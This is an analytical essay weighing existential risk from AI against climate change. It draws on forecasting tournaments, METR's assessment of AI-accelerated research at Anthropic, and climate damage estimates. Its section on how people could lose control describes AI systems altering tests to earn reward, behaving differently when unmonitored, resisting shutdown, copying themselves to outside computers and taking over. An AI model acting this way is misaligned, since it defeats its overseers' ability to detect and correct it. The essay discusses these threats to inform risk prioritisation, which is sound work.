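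The median expert gave a 20% chance of a catastrophe by 2100, and the median superforecaster gave 9%. Their medians for extinction were further apart in relative terms. The table compares both groups' medians with Ord's estimates, which are higher partly because an existential catastrophe can happen without killing anybody and because his estimates cover the hundred years to 2120.

| | Superforecasters: extinction by 2100 | Experts: extinction by 2100 | Ord: existential catastrophe within a century |
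|---|---|---|---|
| All causes | 1% | 6% | 17% |
| AI | 0.38% | 3% | 10% |
| Nuclear war | 0.074% | 0.55% | 0.1% |
| Natural causes, such as asteroids | 0.0043% | 0.004% | 0.01% |
| Climate change | no figure | no figure | 0.1% |

The figures for AI and nuclear war come from experts in those fields, and the total comes from all the experts. The two groups agree almost exactly on natural causes, so experts evidently don't exaggerate every danger. Asteroids have been hitting the Earth for billions of years, so there is a past rate to start from. The groups disagree about dangers that have no such history.

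The threats rank differently depending on whether we estimate the chance of catastrophe or of extinction. Superforecasters thought nuclear war was about twice as likely as AI to kill a tenth of humanity (4% against 2.13%), but that AI was about five times as likely as nuclear war to cause extinction. A hostile AI might look for survivors, whereas a nuclear war would probably leave some in places that nobody had a reason to bomb.

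The organisers also asked participants how they would divide an extra $10,000, or the time of 100 new researchers, among the risks. Both groups gave AI the largest share. After the tournament, the organisers asked the superforecasters again, this time about how to spend $50 billion in a world that had so far spent nothing on any of these risks. The superforecasters put nuclear war first. Hadshar suggests that they saw AI as underfunded at current spending levels but did not think it deserved the most money overall.

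### Why the two sides didn't agree

In *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) conclude that neither the AI experts nor the superforecasters materially changed the other group's views in four months of paid debate. The experts' median estimate of the chance of extinction from AI fell from 6% to 3%, and the superforecasters' fell from 0.5% to 0.38%, but outside news may explain part of these changes. They argue that people who weighed the evidence impartially should have moved closer together, so the result looks more like people searching for support for their existing views. The participants most worried about AI also overestimated how worried everyone else was.

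People who gave a high risk for AI tended to give high risks for pandemics and nuclear war as well. This suggests that part of each estimate reflects how fragile a person thinks the world is in general, which makes the estimates somewhat harder to use for ranking threats. The ratios between one person's estimates may be more trustworthy than the estimates themselves, but they can also vary a lot from one source to another. Ord thought engineered pandemics were about 33 times as dangerous as nuclear war, while the superforecasters thought nuclear war was about seven times as likely to cause extinction as an engineered pathogen.

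Perhaps the participants had too many questions to argue about. The Forecasting Research Institute tested this with a smaller project on AI alone, which Karger described to Rodriguez and Harris. It brought together 22 people, some of whom put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at about 25% and the others at about 0.1%. They spent 50 to 100 hours on the subject and came to understand each other's arguments well, but still disagreed. The organisers then looked for events before 2030 that would narrow the gap between the two groups' estimates. The best one they found would close only about one percentage point of the 25-point gap.

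Yet the two groups' forecasts for the next thousand years were much closer. The worried group gave a 40% chance of extinction or some comparably terrible outcome from AI, and the sceptics gave 30%. Much of their disagreement was about timing. A sceptic who expects the danger to come later has reason to want AI safety work done eventually, but less reason to put it ahead of a threat that is already doing harm.

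### The missing figure for climate change

The tournament produced median estimates of extinction from AI, nuclear war, pathogens and natural causes, but no separate estimate for climate change. This is easy to miss because *Participate in the Hybrid Forecasting-Persuasion Tournament*, the 2022 recruitment notice, listed climate as one of four focuses, and Karger also mentioned it when he described the questions about risk. The climate questions were about things like temperature and the cost of green technology.

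So nobody can cite the tournament to show how many times more likely AI is than climate change to wipe us out. Nor can we estimate the risk from climate change by subtracting the superforecasters' medians for the four named sources, which add up to about 0.47%, from their 1% total. Medians from separate questions need not add up to the total, and any remainder would also have to cover dangers that nobody had named.

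A different group of superforecasters did consider the question that year. Good Judgment's *Superforecasting Long-Term Risks and Climate Change* (2022) reports their combined forecast as a 1% chance that climate change would be a cause of extinction by 2100, and 3% by 2300. Nearly everyone's forecast for 2100 lay between 0 and 1%, and the median of those forecasts was 0.00055%. Only one person went higher, with 10%. The tournament's figures are medians, so it is fairer to compare its 0.38% for AI with the 0.00055%, which is about 700 times lower. Using the combined 1% instead would make climate change look like the greater danger.

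Good Judgment also defined causation broadly. It counted climate change as a cause if extinction would not have happened without it, even if something else killed people directly. The same extinction can therefore be counted under both AI and climate change. One forecaster gave nuclear war a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing extinction and guessed that climate change would be a necessary condition in 10% of those cases, which contributes 1 in 10,000. After doing the same for pandemics, AI, nanotechnology, natural disasters and unknown dangers, the forecaster reached a total of 0.048%, or about 1 in 2,000. Several forecasters thought that the collapse of society was a much more realistic worry than extinction, but nobody estimated its probability.

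The estimates cover democratic erosion less well. The tournament's organisers asked about the future of democracy in the world only in one of the shorter questions. Under their definitions, a permanent worldwide dictatorship that left eight billion people alive would count as neither a catastrophe nor an extinction. Their AI figures also leave out any concentration of power that doesn't kill people on a huge scale. Ord's definition includes such outcomes, so his numbers are the broader measure, even though the tournament's come from more people.

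### How the short-term forecasts turned out

By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had known answers, counting each date as a separate question. The organisers scored them in the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* Both groups had underestimated AI progress, superforecasters more than experts. In July 2025, AI systems reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the world's best school-age mathematicians. Superforecasters had given that a 2.3% chance and experts 8.6%. Across this and three standard tests of AI systems, superforecasters had given the actual outcomes an average probability of 9.7%, and experts 24.6%.

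By contrast, superforecasters and experts overestimated progress in climate technology. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the median superforecaster had expected $4.50 and the median expert $3.50. Machines that take carbon dioxide out of the air captured about 10,000 tonnes that year, but superforecasters had expected 32 times as much and experts 60 times as much.

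Both groups' own answers give them some reason to raise their estimates for AI now. After the tournament, the organisers asked participants to suppose that AI able to replace human labour arrives by 2070. Among those who replied, the superforecasters' median for extinction from AI by 2100 rose from 0.225% to 1%, and the experts' rose from 2% to 6%. If quicker progress makes such AI more likely by 2070, the headline figures from 2022 are probably too low by the forecasters' own reasoning. But when the institute went back to a few participants in May 2023, after the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4, most did not want to change their forecasts, as Astral Codex Ten reports. The case for raising the climate change estimates is weaker, because slow progress on two technologies is weak evidence about extinction, and solar power could still do better than expected.

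Short-term accuracy did not show whose long-term forecasts deserve more trust, although the organisers had hoped it would. Experts and superforecasters scored about equally well overall, and the most accurate participants were about as worried about the long run as the least accurate. Individual forecasters did not even beat a simple rule that assumes nothing will change, partly because many of the questions concerned unlikely events that didn't happen. Medians did better than individuals, which supports using the group figures.

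The next batch of forecasts can be checked in 2030, but the results may not settle much. *Input sought on next steps for the XPT (also, we're hiring!)* explains that people who disagreed strongly about extinction often expected the same things to happen in the near term. If both sides make the same predictions for 2030, the results can't show which of them is right about 2100.

Other forecasters reacted more to the news. On Metaculus, a website where anybody can make predictions, the estimated chance of a catastrophe from AI rose from 6% in summer 2022 to 15% a year later, according to Astral Codex Ten. On a narrower question (lbiii, 2024), Metaculus users in October 2025 gave a 2% chance that AI will reduce humanity to fewer than 5,000 people before 2100, which is between the estimates of the tournament's superforecasters and its experts. Users also estimate that if a global catastrophe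 happens, there is a 27% chance that a failure of AI will be the cause.

### Who took part

The organisers advertised for participants on the Effective Altruism Forum, and about 42% of the experts had been to an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. These figures are from the full results, as quoted by readers below the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*. A sample that draws so heavily on a movement concerned about AI will include many people who chose their field because they were already worried, and its median does not represent the opinion of AI researchers in general.

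However, the experts put the chance of extinction from nuclear war at 0.55%. That is more than five times Ord's figure for an existential catastrophe from nuclear war, even though extinction should be the less likely of the two, so the experts weren't simply repeating the movement's best-known numbers.

Other kinds of selection are harder to judge. About half of the experts dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters, so the expert medians come from those patient enough to finish. The most frightened experts may never have signed up, because they preferred to spend the time reducing the risk. Three superforecasters told Karger they wouldn't take part because they thought the dangers were exaggerated, and including people like them would have lowered that group's estimates further.

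Peter McCluskey, one of the superforecasters more worried about AI, wrote afterwards that he hadn't noticed anyone with substantial expertise in machine learning, though he dealt with only a small share of the participants. He found that many superforecasters were convinced recent progress was hype, and he couldn't get them to look closely enough to see why he disagreed. Astral Codex Ten's author, who had put extinction from AI at 33%, gave a lot of weight to McCluskey's account and lowered his estimate only to 20 or 25% after reading the results. The scores from 2025 make McCluskey's complaint look fair on AI progress, but they don't show that he was right about the danger.

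Reciprocal scoring doesn't settle whose estimates to use either. In both groups, the people who best predicted others' answers gave lower risks. The median estimate of the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 was 0.088% among the top fifth of superforecasters and 0.24% among the top fifth of AI experts. Those are the numbers to use if people who are better at predicting others are also better at predicting the world, but the top fifth of experts was only five people. Superforecasters scored higher overall because they were better at predicting one another, and Hadshar points out that they are a small community whose members have spent years discussing forecasts with each other.

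### Percentages and odds

The organisers also put the same questions to several hundred members of the public outside the tournament. Their median estimates were 5% for extinction by 2100 and 2% for extinction caused by AI, both between the superforecasters' answers and the experts'. The organisers later showed the same people a list of rare events with their true probabilities, such as a 1 in 300,000 chance of being killed by lightning, and asked them to answer again in the form "1 in X". This time the medians were 1 in 15 million for extinction and 1 in 30 million for extinction caused by AI. The overall estimate had fallen by a factor of 750,000, although the respondents had learned nothing new about the dangers.

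The format and the list of examples changed at the same time, so it isn't clear which had the larger effect. When the organisers removed the rarest events from the list, several people picked the lowest number still on it, which suggests that they meant "very unlikely" and used whatever figure was available. The 2% figure may not have been chosen any more carefully. People seldom use percentages for anything rarer than 1 in 100, and "2%" can mean "hardly ever".

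Examples can also improve a guess. During the interview, Karger asked Rodriguez how likely an American is to die from a bee or wasp sting, and she said less than 1 in a million. After hearing the figure for lightning, she changed her answer to 1 in 70,000. The true figure is about 1 in 50,000. One guess proves very little, but it shows that a reference point can raise an estimate as well as lower it. Researchers could use rare events with known rates to test which way of asking works best, and Karger told Rodriguez and Harris that such an experiment was under way.

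Nobody had tested the odds format on the experts or superforecasters. Commenting personally on the institute's announcement, one of its employees expected a smaller effect on them, because most of the experts had already thought about the subject and superforecasters work with probabilities all the time. That is plausible, but even an effect a thousand times weaker than the one on the public would change an estimate several hundredfold.

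The institute's newer work has also had a wording problem. *Introducing LEAP* presents a panel of experts who make repeated forecasts about AI, but not about other threats. In November 2025 a reader objected that the institute had reported the experts' answers as probabilities of different futures without having asked for probabilities, and the institute changed the text.

How much the disagreement between experts and superforecasters matters depends on what the forecasts are used for. Matt Clancy's *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) weighs the benefits of faster science against the dangers it might bring, and its results differ greatly depending on which group's forecasts it uses. Karger advises trying both and being unsure of any conclusion that holds for only one of them.

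The same test works for choosing a cause. The experts' estimate of the chance of extinction from AI is about eight times the superforecasters'. If the thousandfold advantage of joining a neglected field is real, an eightfold difference shouldn't change the ranking. The gap between the public's two answers, 2% and 1 in 30 million, could change it. Counting only people alive today, those chances are equivalent to 160 million and about 270 expected deaths.

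## Judging what could go wrong in the transition to advanced AI

Forecasters who disagree about the chance of extinction from AI mostly disagree about an argument that we can examine one step at a time. 80,000 Hours' *How AI could create the world’s biggest problems* gives a version with five premises: AI could replace human labour in the most valuable kinds of work; this could transform society; the change could be extremely fast; it would bring existential risks along with many other problems; and too few people work on those problems, although the work is useful. The last premise is mainly about where the next person should work. To judge the danger itself, we need to know whether advanced AI may come soon, whether it would speed up science and the economy, whether any of the bad outcomes would be permanent, and whether preparation lags behind.

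The argument for ranking AI first depends more on the harm being permanent than on when advanced AI arrives or how much it changes the economy. If it came in 2060 instead of 2028, the danger might be just as great, but there would be more time to deal with it. If the economy hardly changed, 80,000 Hours thinks people could still use AI to design biological weapons or carry out sophisticated cyberattacks. But if the harm weren't permanent, we would have to compare AI with climate change and democratic erosion on ordinary harm, and both already cause a lot of it.

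### How soon advanced AI may come

The best evidence of 2026 comes from inside Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models. METR, a research organisation that assesses AI systems, spent months studying how much Anthropic was using AI to speed up its own research, and published its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) on 5 November. The main finding, according to Mowshowitz (2026) in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, was that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR saw no bottleneck that would stop the pace from rising further, and guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the current speed-up.

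Outsiders cannot check much of this. Anthropic had the right to redact confidential material, and it removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. It said the details could help other developers. METR also admits that much of the redacted evidence could plausibly be interpreted in several ways. The remaining public evidence is mainly a graph of an internal index that combines many tests of AI ability into one score.

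A doubled pace implies a much larger effect on the researchers themselves. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, works through the arithmetic. (Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment.) Models improve partly because companies train them with more computing power and partly because researchers find better methods. If the extra speed comes only from better methods, those methods have to improve more than twice as fast to double the overall pace. Allowing for uncertainty about the size and cause of the speed-up, Cotra uses a range of 2 to 3 times. Researchers also need computing power to test their ideas. If labour and experiments matter equally, then

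progress in methods ∝ √(research labour × computing power for experiments)

With computing power on its usual trend, labour has to rise by the square of the speed-up, so a speed-up of 2 to 3 times requires 4 to 9 times as much labour. Good ideas also get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones, so Cotra puts the increase needed by now at about 10 times. Anthropic's staff reported a similar figure of 12 times in October, but it comes from informal polls that people answered with emoji, and METR treats it as very loose evidence.

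The AI Futures Project, which wrote the *AI 2027* scenario, changed its forecasts five days after METR published. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) define a superhuman AI researcher as AI that a company would rather rely on entirely than employ the world's best human researchers without any AI. They all now think a company will probably have one in 2027 unless somebody deliberately slows development. They also give a 35–65% chance that AI better than top human experts at virtually every task will arrive before 2028. Less than three months earlier, the forecaster among them who expected a superhuman AI researcher soonest had given only even odds of one before 2029. Under his model, a speed-up as large as METR's findings imply had a probability of less than 4%.

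They tried several ways of extending recent trends:

| Method | Date for a superhuman AI researcher |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent growth in AI's research judgement in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
| Extend staff reports of how much AI speeds them up | Mid-2028 |
| Extend the share of Anthropic's research tasks that AI handles | Late 2027 |
| Extend the growth in speed-up per point on the capability index | July or December 2027 |
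| Run their full model, keeping only the runs that match METR's estimate | February 2027 |

The agreement between these methods is weaker evidence than it looks, because most of them rely on data from Anthropic over a short period. If the company's recent progress turns out to be unusual, those methods will all be wrong. Lifland and colleagues published quickly because they thought the subject was urgent. They warn that the modelling may contain errors, though they doubt that any would change the main conclusions.

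Forecasters have a mixed record on AI progress. In February, *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) found that measurable progress was slower than the pair had expected, at about 65% of the pace in their scenario, a figure they later raised to about 75%. Most other people had expected too little progress, according to *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026), which compared forecasts with 18 months of results. It found that superforecasters and the public had underestimated progress most, and AI experts somewhat less. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic, and things they promised within six months tended to take six to 18 months.

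In *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027*, Tadepalli (2026) disagrees with the new forecast, though he at first largely endorsed METR's findings. One of his objections is that METR studied AI research, so its findings don't show whether a system that excels at AI research would go on to excel at everything else, where useful data may be much harder to collect. Another is that Anthropic may have given its researchers more computing power for experiments, as any sensible company would if AI made them more productive. In one model he uses, if that computing power grew at twice the usual rate, progress would speed up by a factor of 1.24 with no extra help from AI.

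He also finds the staff reports implausible. If AI made each researcher seven times as fast, he calculates, Anthropic should rather lose 98% of its researchers than its best models. When OpenAI asked its own researchers a similar question, the median answer was that they would give up 40% of their colleagues to use the newest AI instead of an older model, GPT-5.2. Tadepalli calculates that this implies a speed-up of only about 1.3 times in labour and 1.10 to 1.12 times in overall progress. The comparison leaves out whatever GPT-5.2 was already contributing, and he expects the true effect to be larger. Still, asking researchers how many colleagues they would give up is a harder test than asking for an emoji, and the gap between 1.3 and 12 is a reason to give self-reports little weight.

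Other forecasts fall in between. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There’s No Time*, gives a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 a somewhat less than 50% chance. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026) expects superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any person, by 2030. Lambert (2026), in *I expect rapid progress but not towards general superintelligence*, thinks models will be superhuman at the engineering side of AI research within a few years, and that this will make experiments much easier but won't make the models very different in kind.

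The gap between 2027 and 2032 is small when comparing advanced AI with climate change. The worst effects of warming will come over many decades, and a forecaster who rejects the 2027 date may still expect advanced AI well before the middle of the century. Lambert's doubt matters more because it concerns whether this kind of progress leads to general superintelligence at all.

### Whether the rest of the world would speed up

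80,000 Hours argues from history that AI could bring rapid change. Farming and steam power let societies support more people and get more out of each one, which led to further inventions. But growth still depended on how fast people could come up with ideas and use them. Because companies can copy AI, it would remove that limit. Estimates of how many copies of an AI engineer could run at once range from thousands to hundreds of millions. If the copies also improved AI, each generation would help build a better one, a process called recursive self-improvement.

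Williams (2026), in *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*, separates three claims that people often treat as one: AI will soon automate most AI research, this will quickly produce superintelligence, and superintelligence will transform the world very shortly afterwards. METR's findings are evidence for the first claim, but they are only indirectly relevant to the second and barely relevant to the third. The case for the third rests mostly on economic models and analogies with earlier revolutions.

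The main doubt is that other constraints may limit AI's effects. Software companies are a useful early case because AI took over their work first. The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan, who leads a research team at Princeton, observed in September 2026 that many teams had AI write nearly all their code. Those teams still needed people and released software only moderately faster, and it was unclear how much their users had gained. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) point out in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* that AI may find drugs sooner, but clinical trials take years.

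A year of experience in one industry can't rule out a much larger effect later, particularly if companies reorganise around AI instead of adding it to old routines. But it does show that AI's ability to do a task is a poor guide to how quickly anything outside the computer will change. It seems safe to expect faster science, but there is weaker support for the much bigger claim that the economy will grow several times faster than it ever has.

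### How people could lose control

Developers train an AI system by rewarding behaviour that scores well, not by writing its goals line by line. The system learns whatever produced the score. Suppose a company wants software that works, and rewards a system for writing software that passes a set of tests. A system that had learned to get past the tests by any means, including changing them, would earn the same reward as one that had learned to write working software.

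This becomes dangerous only if the company misses it. Ordinary faults show up in testing, but a capable system may detect that it is being tested and behave differently when it finds no sign of monitoring. The early steps require little speculation, because researchers have already seen small versions of both problems, in models that exploit flaws in their scoring and models that detect when they are being tested.

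Next, the system needs a reason to resist correction and some means of doing it. It could have a reason without hating anyone or wanting power for its own sake, because almost any goal is easier to reach with more money and computing power, and a system cannot pursue its goal after the company shuts it down. People provide the means when they give AI systems access to code, bank accounts and other machines to make the systems more useful. 80,000 Hours argues that AI would have a much better chance of disempowering humanity if we had already put it in crucial positions throughout the economy.

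Then attempts to correct the system have to fail. The system might have copied itself to computers the company doesn't control. It might have trained its own successors, passing on its goals in a form its developers no longer understand. Or the company could find the fault but hesitate to stop the system, because that would mean stopping half the company's business while a competitor carried on.

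The result is an existential catastrophe only if people also cannot recover later. AI systems that controlled enough factories, weapons and computers would not age or depend on followers who might desert them, as a human dictator does. Mowshowitz distinguishes a visible takeover from the "point of no return", after which human decisions can no longer change the outcome. He considers it unlikely but realistically possible that humanity will pass that point in 2027. He also reports that the longtime AI safety researcher Paul Christiano thinks a takeover could happen within six to 12 months. The point of no return might come before anything looks wrong, so waiting for clear proof is a poor plan.

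The best reason for doubt is that all of these steps have to happen, and people can interrupt any of them. This is why Carlsmith's estimate shrank as he multiplied the probabilities of the steps. The evidence is also weaker for the later steps. Nobody has seen a system defeat a determined worldwide attempt to shut it down, let alone hold on to power afterwards, so belief in the last two steps rests on reasoning about systems that do not exist.

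Narayanan thinks people can stay in control without approving everything AI does, provided they check the process at enough points and put enough effort into understanding it. But he says this could fail when AI carries out AI research from start to finish. He quotes a similar statement from OpenAI, which says nobody should attempt fully autonomous self-improvement until it is safe, because people could lose practical control over research they no longer understand. This danger deserves more weight because both a prominent sceptic and a leading developer point to it.

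### Handing over decisions bit by bit

People could also lose control gradually, without any AI system seizing it. Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and colleagues describe how in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), starting from the observation that economies and governments serve people partly because they need them. Companies need workers and customers, and states need taxpayers and soldiers. This gives ordinary people some power even where their votes count for little.

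AI would weaken people's control over institutions through a series of reasonable decisions. For example, a bank lets AI approve loans because it makes fewer mistakes than people do. Its competitors follow, since a bank that pays people to do the same work more slowly will lose customers. Ministries begin to use AI to draft rules, partly because the companies they regulate have become too fast and complicated for officials to follow. As wages shrink as a share of the economy, governments raise less of their tax from workers, which weakens one of their reasons to keep workers content. Meanwhile, companies that run on AI have more money to spend on politics. Each change makes the next one easier. Eventually people may be unable to steer the institutions they depend on for food and safety, although nobody chose that outcome.

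Testing individual AI systems would not prevent this, because the result would be the same even if every system in the story did exactly what its owner asked. The authors therefore treat it as a separate route to existential catastrophe.

A slow process does give people time to notice and object. They would still have votes, property and courts, and they could tax AI companies or reserve some decisions for humans. It's also uncertain whether people will become so dispensable. Narayanan expects AI to take over whatever people can specify as a task, leaving them the work between those tasks, which is hard to formalise but still essential. If he is right, people will keep their bargaining power.

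However, noticing a problem may not be enough to fix it. A bank or a country that holds back alone bears all the disadvantages while its rivals benefit, and climate change shows that such a problem can last long after it is widely recognized. Gradual disempowerment is the more believable route in its early stages, because it requires only competition and convenience. It is less certain that the loss of power would be permanent. People have lost power to institutions before and won it back, usually because the institutions still needed them, but experts disagree about whether AI would end that need.

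### Whether preparation lags behind

Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold for "dramatically accelerated" progress. The company reaches it when its models improve twice as fast as the best sustained rate before AI contributed much, and AI is plausibly the cause. Shortly before METR published its findings, Anthropic stated in its stock-market filing that it "may imminently meet" this threshold. Cotra thinks the findings show that the company had already met it.

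METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published the same day, agrees with Anthropic that the models of mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe. But it finds it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. A late warning did no damage when the model turned out to be low-risk, but if progress keeps accelerating, models will improve more during a delay of the same length.

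One can read this episode more kindly, since Anthropic defined a threshold in advance, let outsiders inspect confidential data and allowed them to publish an awkward conclusion. Few industries do that voluntarily. But because Anthropic has the right to redact the evidence, governments and the public still have to rely on METR's word.

Lifland and colleagues believe companies are not on track to give a superhuman AI researcher the right goals, and that China could probably steal the method for training one. They want an industry-wide pause followed by an international agreement. Mowshowitz has seen no plan that would make superintelligence likely to go well if somebody builds it in 2027. They were all worried long before this autumn. Someone who expects slower progress has reason to think preparation could catch up. AI that speeds up research might also speed up safety research, but companies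 would then be relying on systems whose goals they had not yet managed to check.

The two sides come closest to agreeing on this premise. Kapoor and colleagues doubt that superintelligence will overcome every obstacle, but they also think society is badly prepared. They would put the missing effort into something other than giving AI the right goals, which is only one defence on their list. The most neglected defence, in their view, is resilience, the ability of hospitals, networks and governments to withstand harm when other defences fail.

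### What 272 experts expect by 2030

The broadest recent survey of AI risks is MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence* (June 2026). It used the Delphi method, in which experts give estimates, see the group's answers and reasons, and then revise their own. Over three rounds, 272 experts judged 24 AI risks. For 18 of them, the average estimate was at least a 10% chance of a catastrophic outcome by 2030 if governments and companies carried on as they were.

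That sounds far worse than the tournament of 2022, in which even the experts put extinction from AI at 3% by 2100, mainly because the Delphi study defines catastrophe so broadly. Its definition includes any of more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in damage, or a severe intangible harm such as the collapse of democratic norms. The tournament's threshold for a catastrophe was the death of a tenth of humanity, about 800 times as many people. Single hurricanes have done more than $100 billion in damage, and Covid-19 caused at least seven million confirmed deaths. An expert could consistently expect several such catastrophes by 2030 and give extinction almost no chance.

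It would also be a mistake to add the risks together. If 18 independent risks each had a 10% chance, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be

1 − 0.9¹⁸ ≈ 0.85

or 85%. But the risks overlap heavily. If two companies raced each other to release an unsafe model and criminals used it to attack a power grid, the same disaster could count under competition, governance failure, dangerous capabilities and cyberattacks. The published figures are also means, which a few very high answers can pull up.

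The experts expected the most severe harm from dangerous capabilities, competition between developers, weapons and cyberattacks, power centralisation and false information. AI pursuing its own goals against human wishes was not in the top five, although "dangerous capabilities" includes deception and self-copying, which a loss of control would probably involve. Looking only five years ahead, this group was more worried about what people and companies would do with AI than about AI acting for itself.

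The experts also estimated the risks if everyone made practical, cost-effective efforts to reduce them. All 24 risks still had more than a 5% chance of catastrophe, and five had more than a 10% chance: dangerous capabilities, weapons and cyberattacks, power centralisation, inequality and unemployment, and environmental harm. These estimates support the claim that current preparation falls short, at least against this low threshold. The panel was broader than the tournament's group of AI experts, with members from universities, safety institutes, governments and large companies. But they had all chosen to work on AI or its risks, and nobody asked them about climate change or elections on the same scale, so the study cannot show that AI should come before either.

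### AI as a normal technology

The most developed case against treating AI as a special emergency is *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay by Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor that the Knight First Amendment Institute published in April 2025. The title misleads people. Narayanan and Kapoor count electricity and the internet as normal technologies, so "normal" allows for enormous effects. They had to explain in a follow-up, *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), that it doesn't mean mundane or predictable either. They reject the picture of AI as something like a separate species, highly autonomous and perhaps superintelligent.

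Their central claim is that an invention changes society only after people have turned it into products, adopted them, and rearranged their work, laws and habits around them. These later stages happen only as fast as organisations change. If that remains true, even very capable AI will spread slowly enough for courts, regulators and competitors to respond, and for society to fix mistakes as it goes.

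Narayanan has since argued that handing a research task to AI is a long way from automating the whole process around it, and that automating the process need not speed up progress. Individual scientists have been getting more productive for years, while science as a whole has slowed down by most measures. AI could make this worse, because researchers who consult similar models may end up with similar ideas. Output is easy to count, but real progress becomes clear only in retrospect, so a company could spend a year optimising the wrong thing.

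Kapoor and colleagues have also begun to test AI agents on open-ended research, where no automatic check can confirm success. Expert reviewers firmly rejected the agents' first papers. This result is the part of the case most likely to become outdated, since Narayanan himself thinks developers may soon overcome such limits. The group plans to repeat the tests as models improve.

The pseudonymous blogger theahura (2026), in *AI is not a normal technology*, replies that the dispute depends entirely on whether AI can eventually do everything a person can. If it can, no essential human work will remain to slow things down. He sees no reason why any skill should be out of reach, since a company can pay people to record themselves working and train the next model on the recordings. This is a fair challenge to the idea that people will always keep the work in between. It is less effective against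 clinical trials, which take years because a drug's effects on the body take time to appear, whoever runs the trial.

In a more limited reply, Patel agrees with the sceptics that today's models cannot simply take over white-collar jobs, because they lack some basic abilities to learn. He has argued this himself for a year and a half, but he doesn't expect the weakness to last. On this account, the two sides agree that results in offices have been disappointing so far, and disagree about the next few years.

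Another problem with relying on slow institutions is that they delay only the uses of AI that need their approval. A hospital may take ten years to adopt a new system, but someone who uses AI to attack the hospital's network needs nobody's permission. Kapoor and colleagues accept that highly capable models will be widely available, which is why they put so much weight on resilience.

In a July 2026 talk, *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan (2026) said he thinks the framework is correct "unless and until" there is a discontinuity, for example through recursive self-improvement. METR's findings don't show that such a discontinuity has happened, since people still direct the research at Anthropic, but they make it harder to treat as remote.

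If Narayanan and Kapoor are right, AI still needs a great deal of attention, and not only from machine learning specialists. But the case for putting AI ahead of climate change or democratic erosion would be much weaker, because that case depends mostly on outcomes that happen too fast to correct and then last forever.

### What a good transition could do for other problems

AI could help with the other problems people might choose to work on. 80,000 Hours expects it to bring medical breakthroughs and new technology for dealing with climate change, though AI's demand for energy counts against the climate benefit. Kapoor and colleagues cite driverless cars, which they think are already safer than human drivers. At first, these benefits seem to be a reason to build advanced AI as quickly as possible and rely on it to solve the other problems.

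Companies already have good reason to pursue these benefits because they can sell them, but they have less reason to pay for safety. As MIT notes, a developer that slows down to invest in safety puts itself at a competitive disadvantage, while everyone shares the gain. A donor who wants AI to cure diseases may therefore achieve more by preventing a disaster that would end the research, or by speeding up drug trials, than by funding another model.

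Delaying advanced AI would also do harm, since people will die of diseases that an earlier AI might have cured. Suppose advanced AI would bring the same benefit every year, and waiting one year would cut the chance of permanently losing all of it by one percentage point. The delay would lose one year of benefits and save, on average, 1% of all the years to come, so it is worthwhile if the benefits would otherwise last more than 100 years. Somebody who counts only people alive today, with perhaps 40 years left on average, would want the year's delay to cut the risk by at least 2.5 percentage points. Including the lives that the catastrophe itself might take would make waiting look better on either view.

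## Judging the threat from climate change and ecological loss

Most of the argument about AI concerns harm that nobody has seen yet. Climate change is already doing a great deal of harm, and scientists can measure much of it. People disagree about whether it could become far worse. The evidence is good for the harm we should expect this century, thin for a global catastrophe and very thin for an existential catastrophe.

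### The damage to expect this century

The World Health Organization projected in 2014 that climate change would cause about 250,000 extra deaths a year between 2030 and 2050, from childhood malnutrition, malaria, diarrhoea and heat. That now looks too low, at least for heat, which accounted for only 38,000 of the deaths projected for 2030. The Lancet Countdown, an annual review of climate and health, estimated in 2025 that heat killed about 546,000 people a year worldwide between 2012 and 2021. Vicedo-Cabrera, Scovronick and colleagues (2021) attributed 37% of heat deaths in 43 countries to human-caused warming, and the same share of the Lancet Countdown's total would be about 200,000 a year. Climate Action Tracker's *Warming Projections Global Update* (2026), from a group that estimates the warming implied by governments' policies, puts heat deaths in Europe last summer at more than 50,000.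 Milder winters also save lives, and cold still kills several times as many people as heat, so the net toll from temperature is smaller than these figures suggest. It falls mostly on hot, poor countries.

Estimates of lost income differ by about a factor of ten. *Policies, projections, and the social cost of carbon* (Barrage and Nordhaus, 2024) puts the loss at 3.1% of world output if warming reaches 3°C. *The Macroeconomic Impact of Climate Change* (Bilal and Känzig, 2024) estimates a loss of 12% for each degree of warming. It looks at years when the whole planet was unusually warm, while most earlier studies tracked hot years in individual countries. Another well-known figure, a 19% loss of income by mid-century, came from a paper in *Nature* that its authors retracted in December 2025, after other economists found that faulty data from Uzbekistan had distorted the result.

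Even the high estimate describes a loss from a richer future, not a collapse. Suppose income per person would grow by 1.5% a year without further warming, which would roughly triple it by 2100. Another 1.4°C at 12% per degree would cut the final figure by about 17%, leaving people on average about two and a half times as rich as today. That is still a huge loss, and some countries might not grow at all. The calculation also assumes that the world economy keeps working.

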